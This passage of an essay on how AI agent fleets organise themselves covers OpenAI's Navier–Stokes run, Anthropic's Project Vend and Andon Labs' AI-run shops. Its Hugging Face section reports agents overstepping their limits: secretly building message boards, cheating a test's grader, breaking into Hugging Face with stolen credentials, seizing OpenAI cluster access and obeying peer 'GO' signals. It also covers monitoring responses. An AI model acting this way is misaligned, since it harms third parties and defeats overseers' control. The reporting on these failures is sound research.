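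*Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a commentary by the technology company noze, goes too far the other way. It lists five decisions that people made, including the choice of versions and the move to Navier–Stokes, and concludes that none of them is "a model capability". But the fact that people made these decisions in this run doesn't show that a model couldn't have.

A run at Anthropic in August suggests that a model could make at least some of these decisions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how a staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Claude made all the mathematical choices, generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. It didn't prove the hypothesis,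 but it proved that more than 66 percent of the zeros in question are where the hypothesis places them, up from about 42 percent. Claude had to decide which ideas deserved more work, which is close to what OpenAI's researchers did when they moved agents to Navier–Stokes, though on a far smaller scale.

### Three messages an hour

By OpenAI's count, the agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages in the course of solving Navier–Stokes. Dividing these evenly among 10,000 agents gives:

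130 billion ÷ 10,000 = 13 million tokens per agent

2.7 million ÷ 10,000 = 270 messages per agent

270 ÷ 88 hours ≈ 3 messages an hour

The agents therefore wrote an average of about 48,000 tokens, or some 36,000 words, for every message they sent. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the messages. If they averaged 500 tokens, they made up about 1 percent of the output, and the agents did the great majority of their work alone.

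These figures are rough. OpenAI says only that the number of agents was "on the order of 10,000", and many can't have worked on the problem for the full 88 hours, because people moved them to it partway through. If all 10,000 had worked only for the last 38 hours, the rate would be 7 messages an hour instead of 3. The totals may also include groups that worked on other versions of the problem and found nothing. The average doesn't show whether the agents contributed equally or a few hundred sent most of the messages.

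Even so, the totals rule out some ways of working. A group of 10,000 agents has nearly 100 million one-way links if every agent is linked to every other. If each message went to a single agent, at least 97 percent of those links were never used, while if each message went to everyone, every agent received more than eight messages a second for 88 hours. The agents probably formed smaller groups or posted to shared places where others could look things up. OpenAI has published nothing about this, though it would be the most useful part of the run for anyone designing a large fleet.

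It is also unclear how much the group's size mattered. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours), and the Navier–Stokes proof took up to 880,000. Nobody has reported what 100 agents could have done on Navier–Stokes with more time and the Euler result in their prompts.

### What it cost

OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the cost of the run. Axios reports that OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars". Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

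Outside estimates are compatible with this but no more precise. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. But OpenAI used a different model, whose running costs are unknown, and the calculation leaves out input tokens. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate of several million to about ten million dollars for a customer paying list prices, and a guess that OpenAI itself spent closer to one million.

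### Mollick's argument that organising agents is easy

The Navier–Stokes run was a large part of why Mollick changed his mind about whether people need to design organisations for agents. He argued in October 2026 that OpenAI had set the goals but provided very little structure, and that the agents had handled the rest.

He explains this partly by what AI researchers call the Bitter Lesson. One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* illustrates it with chess programs, where raw computing power and general learning methods beat knowledge built in by experts. He left open then whether the lesson would extend to work, but he now thinks it has. People used to write long chains of prompts to lead a model through a task, until newer models became better at planning the steps themselves, and he sees organising a team as another skill of this kind. Codex started three agents when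 he asked it for ideas for his next post, and when he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen and worked out the details.

The other part of Mollick's explanation is that AI agents don't compete for promotion or defend their departments, so a fleet can do without much of the management that people need. He regards much of management, including bonuses and layers of supervision, as a response to what economists call the principal–agent problem, which arises when someone hired to act for another person has goals of their own. Employees may also keep information to themselves or forget to pass it on. Mollick accepts that the principal–agent problem can reappear between the fleet and the people it works for. He points to GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI shelved in October because in testing it had acted without permission and misreported what it had done. Agents can also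 coordinate in ways nobody planned, as they did in the Hugging Face incident that summer.

The argument about motives is convincing but incomplete, because agents also have organisational problems unrelated to ambition. Cursor's equal agents avoided the hard parts of the browser, and the mathematical agents that Lattimer and colleagues studied tended to settle on one idea too early. OpenAI's researchers guarded against the second problem by keeping the groups apart, encouraging different approaches and sharing the best ideas only later. This arrangement has little structure, but it suits the problem and resembles the phased organisation that did best in Lattimer and colleagues' experiment.

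Mollick also asks how a human manager could have decided which of 2.7 million messages mattered. The agents had to decide that themselves within their groups, but people had Codex do it between groups. No one repeated the run without this help or with a more elaborate structure, so we can't conclude from the proof that the agents would have succeeded alone or that more structure wouldn't have helped. Elsewhere, changing the structure has greatly changed the results.

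### One proof and ten thousand tickets

A proof is an unusually forgiving thing to organise for, because only one agent or group has to find it. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^10,000 > 99.99%

Now suppose that the support desk's agents handle 10,000 tickets, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake on each. The chance that they make no serious mistake at all is

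0.999^10,000 < 0.01%

and on average ten customers are badly served. OpenAI's agents were not independent, since they ran the same model and exchanged ideas, so the first figure is too optimistic for a real fleet. But the contrast holds. Thousands of failed attempts at a proof cost only computing, while a failed attempt at a refund reaches a customer.

This works only if there is a way to recognise the successful attempt. In mathematics Lean can do that, and noze argues that OpenAI's method will carry over only to fields that have their own mechanical checker. Lean checks only the code it is given, which may differ from the written proof. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a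 solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

An experiment by Gusev and Bernal Neira supports Mollick's point about organising and shows that the next difficulty is checking the results. They gave fleets of publicly available coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and tools, and a standing instruction to make useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas but required a fresh agent to review every result. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that checking everything would take them months.

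The support desk's manager agent has a harder time checking its decisions than either group of researchers. No program can check whether unsolved tickets should go to a person after 24 hours or 48, and the effect on customers may take weeks to appear. Mollick says he doesn't know how well self-organising agents handle the "long, unglamorous work" that takes up most of an organisation's time. Such work also has a much smaller token budget. At 40 million tokens a day, the support desk would need almost nine years to use as many as OpenAI's agents wrote for Navier–Stokes in less than four days.

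## The Hugging Face incident: agents that organised themselves without permission

OpenAI let its Navier–Stokes agents message each other, but two months earlier, in July 2026, another group of its agents had organised themselves without permission to communicate. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to cooperate, put any of them in charge or chosen Hugging Face as the target.

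Most of the detail comes from two accounts published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) is the company's own account.

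### From a request for help to an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in an internal service that many agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 per agent, compared with about 270 messages per agent in the Navier–Stokes run. About 95 percent of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

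The agents had left notes for each other on an earlier message board in the same service since May, during training. OpenAI unknowingly wiped that board when it rebuilt the service after an outage in early July. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June staff traced a security alert to a test in which agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

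On the new board, agents began by asking for help with their tasks, but they soon spent most of their effort on ways to cheat on the test. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next day, agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

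### A coordinator that nobody appointed

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget found the board and asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. Wijk and colleagues call the newer agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of its name removed. PHASEONE[big] wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should delegate instead of trying to "own everything".

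PHASEONE[big] went on to send hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share of all assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July, and was about 10 percent over all the periods when it was active. Recipients often split up the work and passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

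The agents seem to have been organised more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a "boss" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Agents other than the "boss" sent nine out of ten assignments. Explicit coordination, including assignments, plans and requests to pause, made up only about 5 percent of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify. More than half shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. The 5 percent is probably too low, because they sorted messages mainly by their opening words, so an order phrased as a question was counted as a question.

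Leadership also changed with the work. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments during the Hugging Face attack, but the main coordinators were agents such as JAN183411, which had been the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. The attackers divided into "lanes", and JAN183411 and a few others assigned agents to them. Agents seem to have gained influence by having something the others needed, such as notes, a large budget or a way in.

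Cursor's agents had equal status, and none became a leader even when their work stalled. They coordinated through a file for claiming tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents could write anything to each other. OpenAI's model was also newer, and its training had included working with other agents. Either the difference in communication or the difference in models could explain why coordinators emerged among OpenAI's agents but not Cursor's.

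### HOLD, VETO and owner

Within days the agents had a vocabulary for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to pause, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO to block another agent's proposal. An "owner" was responsible for a project or a shared file.

Sometimes these rules worked well. In one team, a file that everyone needed disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case and announced a countdown so that others could object. When no one objected, it restored the file, and the owner later returned and thanked it.

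A veto stopped one part of the attack. An agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had taken over, and suggested writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access. It asked the others to consent or veto. An agent called 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use, vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent then dropped it.

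At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none answered. Another found that its files had changed despite its HOLD and blamed someone "reckless or malign", in the investigators' paraphrase. During the attack, one agent's programs kept clogging a queue that other agents were using, and the agent ignored their requests to pause.

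The agents also mistook these signals for real authority. One was reluctant to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and noted that its task did not cover them. Then another agent, which had no more right to authorise the step than the first, posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

New conventions spread unevenly. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox because the main board was overcrowded, but no other agent ever wrote to it. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who sent them. At least 19 agents adopted this and signed 429 messages that day. At least one reader acted on a signed message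 without checking the signature.

### Spending other agents' budgets

OpenAI had given each agent its own budget, and neither account describes any way for agents to transfer it. The group instead gave long projects to agents with plenty of budget left, as when PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to PHASEONE[big], and gave dangerous experiments to agents that were nearly finished.

The experiments could crash an agent's run or make its own task unwinnable, and often only other agents would benefit from the result. PHASEONE[big] therefore made some long-running agents recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

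The recruiters' case was that one agent's loss could help hundreds. Suppose a recruit has a 2 percent chance of solving its own task, and the experiment has a 10 percent chance of working. If it works, it raises the chances of 200 other agents by 1 percentage point each. The expected gain and loss, in solved tasks, are:

gain to the group = 0.10 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.2

loss to the recruit = 0.02

By this calculation, the recruit should volunteer. The numbers are invented, but the agents reasoned in much the same way. The conclusion depends on whether the recruit really has so little to lose. Many recruits thought they had already ruined their chances, because they had seen an answer by improper means and expected the grader to disqualify them. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had got its answer. They could have submitted the answer and passed.

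The recruiters could be pushy. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent it had nothing to lose and wrote "please honor commit". KAM1196A noted that its "gut says don't throw away" the budget it had left, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

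An agent called 53927 tried to force its computer to restart and never reported back. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning against repeating the attempt. Another agent put its own result ahead of the group. It had come up with a popular type of experiment and prepared its own version, but deleted it minutes before handing in its task because the risk to that result was too high.

Some of these experiments produced information that no agent could have obtained alone, because it appeared only after the volunteer's run had ended. But by 13 July the group had no general way to fool the grader it imagined. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

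### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Activity on the board then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended the runs, but they don't know what.

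Activity fell after the attack lost its leaders, but it might have fallen anyway, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had turned up little that helped with the test. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, a new coordinator had emerged and agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems.

On 19 July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to them, and the company began shutting down the test. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, counts three successive "civilizations": the board that OpenAI wiped in July, the group that attacked Hugging Face, and the group that got into OpenAI itself. Agents continued to organise after the loss of one board and one set of coordinators.

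### Why the agents took part

The evidence on motive is what the agents wrote in their reasoning before they acted, which may not be a complete record of why they acted. It points first to the impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

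(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason. A large budget gave an agent with a hopeless task days to look for another way, whereas a small one would have run out.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why each of 100 agents had joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. The model found that 97 wanted information about the grader and 89 wanted a solution or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to be useful rather than because a coordinator had sent them.

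In their everyday work, agents regularly shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and they rarely made explicit trades. OpenAI traces this behaviour to training in which some agents had an official tool for working together. Agents without the tool occasionally found other ways to do so, and training rewarded them when this worked.

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused, including one that called what the others were doing to Hugging Face "clearly unethical".

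In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a person, and none in which an agent tried. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user," and didn't look for another route. Another agent found an exposed private key and called for urgent containment, but it sent the message to the board.

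### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data came from the last week. That left out most of the earlier message boards and the later break-in at OpenAI. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

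They also had far more material than three people could read, so they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts. Agents running that same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra told Axios that the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm it.

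The basic counts are more reliable than the explanations of the agents' motives, because the investigators could check the counts against the board. They picked 100 messages at random and traced all but one to an agent in their transcripts. Explanations of what an agent meant by a message, or why it obeyed one, relied much more on the AI's interpretation.

Critics objected mainly to the terms. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided only one week of data. The letter also mentioned nearly 20,000 more posts that researchers had since found. Around the same time, Fortune (2026) reported on another agent message board, on a German wiki. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that AI companies can give investigators access, because investigators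 can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

Wijk and colleagues, the investigators, had already conceded some of this in their report and answered some of it. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. OpenAI invited them back twice when they found gaps, and the final set of transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity on the board. They consider the arrangement an excellent precedent, but admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls. After OpenAI first disclosed the incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour, as The Decoder reported, but the terms it agreed with OpenAI on 29 July ruled out much of that.

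### Powers that nobody had granted

| Power | What OpenAI had set up | What the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staffing | OpenAI started every agent and gave it one task | Assigned each other work, named owners and recruiters, and talked some agents into risking or ending their runs |
| Communication | No contact between agents | Built a message board, then mailboxes and signed messages |
| Rules | Each agent followed the test's instructions | Invented HOLD, GO, VETO and ownership |
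| Resources | A separate budget for each agent | Matched work to the budget each agent had left, and used outside accounts and computers |

The agents used all four system-level powers to some extent, though OpenAI had granted them none. They also bypassed the outer limits meant to contain them, such as the ban on internet access. Their weakest power was staffing. Neither account reports that they could create new agents, as Kimi's orchestrator routinely does, so they depended on OpenAI to keep launching more.

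Kimi's orchestrator creates subagents by calling a tool, so Moonshot could end that power by removing the tool. PHASEONE[big] had no such tool. It wrote its assignments as text, which worked only because other agents chose to act on them. Agents can therefore become managers even when a company gives them no management tools, provided that they can read each other's messages and are inclined to cooperate.

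OpenAI's response deals with both conditions. It is isolating its research systems more strictly, which should leave agents fewer places to write to each other. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. At the end of August, OpenAI still had its largest planned training run on hold while it tested these and other safeguards.

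OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning during this test, and now requires such monitoring for all tests of comparably capable models that use tools. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence that they would catch agents organising in some other way.

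## Project Vend and simulated AI companies: agents that handle money and staff

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had computing budgets but no money to manage. In 2025 Anthropic gave one of its models a small business to run, which served real customers and lost money. The experiment, called Project Vend, began with a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, built the system and restocked the shelves.

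### One shopkeeper

The first shopkeeper was a single agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, kept notes on its balance and dealt with customers over Slack.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at making money. Anthropic reports that a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its funds fell most steeply when it bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

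Claudius also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate made up 99 percent of its customers. With that discount, an item that costs $8 and is priced at $10 sells at a loss of 50 cents. Claudius agreed with criticism of the discount and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

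Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius got a customer records system, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and links for collecting payment before it placed an order. It still could not pay for anything, because Anthropic withheld the payment interface to make it check with a person before every purchase.

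Anthropic also put a second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, above Claudius. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a shared Slack channel. In one message, Seymour praised a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target, demanded to approve all financial decisions and banned margins under 50 percent. Seymour also reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

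| What Anthropic counted | After Seymour's arrival |
| --- | --- |
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently | Seymour refused over 100 and approved about eight times as many |

Seymour approved about 89 percent of the requests. Much of the generosity seems to have shifted from discounts to refunds and credits, and a full refund costs a shop more than a 25 percent discount. On some mornings, Anthropic's staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

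Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during the second phase, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful. Many of its products made a decent profit, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

### Why a checklist did more than a boss

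One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

Seymour was less help because it ran on the same model as Claudius. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made its agents do business like a friend who wants to be nice, and a manager with the same training has the same inclination. If Claudius fell for 20 of every 100 bad requests, a manager that also fell for a fifth of them, but for unrelated reasons, would let 4 through, while one that found the same stories convincing would let through all 20. Seymour was also judging requests that Claudius had already decided to forward.

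A procedure can work even if neither agent becomes harder to persuade. If a customer wants a cube for $40 and the search shows that it costs $55, even an easily persuaded agent can see that the sale would lose money. But a procedure only covers the cases its author thought of. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Seymour called the idea brilliant, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

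Neither agent was good at checking who was in charge. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, Claudius came to believe that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to restore Seymour. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were testing a machine of their own, gave Claudius a fake document in which a board of directors suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales. According to a passage from the article quoted on Hacker News, Claudius relayed the news, Seymour accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine went bankrupt.

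Anthropic's view of what helped is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because it changed the model, tools, prompts and management over the same months that its employees were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

### Luna and its human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. The lab had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

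Luna advertised jobs for human workers and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026), but then failed to schedule any staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026).

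Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, lists what Luna had done without anyone's approval: ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranging to sell local art, and changing the staff's hours. Luna referred problems with broken tools and strategic questions to its human overseers, the "Board". According to the post, Luna could "technically" fire people but wouldn't do so lightly.

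Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, says Luna approved every request for time off, even when that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna's only response was some version of "no stress". It also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

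Luna needed a lot of human help with the dismissal that Andon Labs announced in August. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, so the lab told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning and then dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

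The accounts differ on what happened before the firing. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, says that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, which is hard to reconcile with 27 late arrivals and no reprimand. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs calling this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a human. "Recommended" is a fairer word than "fired", because the lab raised the question and approved Luna's answer. A newer model did not make Luna much stricter. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

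After five months, just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). (Entrepreneur says the shop was "down $62,000", probably mistaking the balance for the loss.) Revenue was about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day. Luna had estimated early on that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg.

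The true loss is probably larger than the fall in the balance. The balance fell by nearly $40,000 and the shop took in $20,000, so it spent just under $60,000. Five months' rent came to $37,500, leaving less than $22,500, which could hardly cover stock, decorating and two or three people's wages. Andon Labs also owes Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of Claude.

Ynetnews reports that Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, blames the losses on Luna's leniency. Late openings probably added to the losses, but high prices are a likelier cause. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

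Andon Labs has since given an agent called Mona a café in Stockholm to run. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes Mona as having full operational authority. Mona recruited its own barista. In its first week of stocking the café, it ordered 120 eggs, although there was no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's stranger purchases.

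### A company of agents with a human chief executive

Project Vend gave its agents job titles but no way to hire or dismiss one another. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a company of AI agents with a complete personnel system. The chief executive is the only human, and the founding staff are four agents: a human resources manager, an executive assistant, a chief operating officer and a chief sales officer.

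Each agent consists of a "Talent", which is a package of instructions, tools and working principles, and a "Container", which is the harness that runs it. Keeping them separate lets the company recruit agents built for different harnesses and manage them all the same way.

When a project needs a skill that no agent on the staff has, the human resources agent searches an online marketplace of ready-made agents, ranks the candidates by skills and user ratings, and sends a shortlist to the human chief executive. After the chief executive chooses one, the software installs the new agent and gives it access to its tools.

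A supervising agent must accept each piece of work before any other task can build on it. If the supervisor hasn't accepted the work after three rounds of review, the matter goes to a higher supervisor. Work pauses when a project reaches its cost budget.

The company also reviews its agents. After every three projects, the human resources agent assesses the quality of each participant's work, how often it passed review and how well the participant collaborated. An agent that fails three assessments in a row goes on an improvement plan, with coaching, different tasks and closer supervision. If it fails once more, the system automatically removes it and flags the vacancy, so an agent that failed every assessment would be removed after 12 projects.

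Anthropic had to impose procedures on Claudius, but this fleet can write its own. After a project, the chief operating officer gathers the agents' self-assessments and turns the lessons into standing procedures, which the system adds to the relevant agents' instructions in later projects. One such procedure requires agents to review how two halves of a program will exchange data before joining them.

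Yu and colleagues tested OneManCompany on PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects, each defined by a requirements document. The human resources agent recruited an engineer, an architect and a code reviewer at the start. The company had one attempt at each project and scored 84.67 percent. The best earlier result was 69.19 percent, from a single agent running Claude 4.5.

The recruits ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, and the comparison includes no single agent running on it, so some of the 15-point gain may come from the model. Yu and colleagues describe the score as the share of tasks completed, but a share of 50 tasks would be a multiple of 2 percent. The reported score is not, so it must average something finer, such as partial credit or repeated runs. The work cost $345.59, or $6.91 a project, and they give no costs for the other systems.

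The score also doesn't show that agents benefit from having a personnel department. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested how much the assessments, improvement plans or removals contribute. Their case studies include one example of an alternative to dismissal. After a human tester rejected a fighting game's artwork because the animation frames were cut wrongly, the managing agents gave the art agent a new tool for cutting them, and it redid the job successfully.

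### When one more agent is worth its cost

OneManCompany removes agents for poor work, so it would keep one that works well but isn't needed. A third code reviewer could pass every assessment without ever finding a fault that the other two had missed. Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, offers a theory of how many agents of each kind a fleet should have, adapted from the economics of growth. Agents of the same kind form a family, and the size N of family j changes at the rate

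dNⱼ/dt = Vⱼ · Nⱼ

where Vⱼ is the value that one more agent would add, minus the cost of running it. A family grows while another agent is worth more than it costs, shrinks when it is worth less, and stays the same size when the two are equal. The running costs of all the families together must fit within a budget.

Suppose that the nth technical agent on the support desk adds 300/n dollars of value a day and costs $20 a day. The tenth agent adds $30, so it is worth having, but the twentieth adds only $15. The family settles at 15 agents, because the fifteenth adds exactly the $20 it costs. A budget of $240 a day would limit the desk to 12 agents, even though a thirteenth would add about $23.

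This is a mathematical model and does not describe any fleet Garnier has observed. To use it, a manager agent would have to know how much one more agent is worth, which Kimi's training could not measure.

Garnier also argues that a fleet whose families help or hinder each other may have several stable sizes, or may grow and shrink in endless cycles. The numerical examples don't support this. They measure value on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale Garnier's own equations give the settled size of a family as

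N = wη / c

where w is the weight placed on the family's output, η is how strongly output rises with the number of agents, and c is the cost of each agent. Garnier's figures for the first family (0.35, 0.7 and 1) give 0.245 agents, but the reported answer is about 4.2. The sizes of the other families don't appear in the formula at all, so they can't cause cycles in these examples.

### Spending, hiring and firing

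| | What the AI could spend | Whom it could hire | What needed a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claudius and Seymour Cash | Nothing directly, though they set prices and granted discounts, refunds and credits | Nobody | Every purchase |
| Luna | The $100,000 budget, by company card | Shop workers, with Andon Labs as their legal employer | Dismissals and matters of pay |
| OneManCompany | Computing, up to a cost budget | Agents from a marketplace | Every hire, but no removals |

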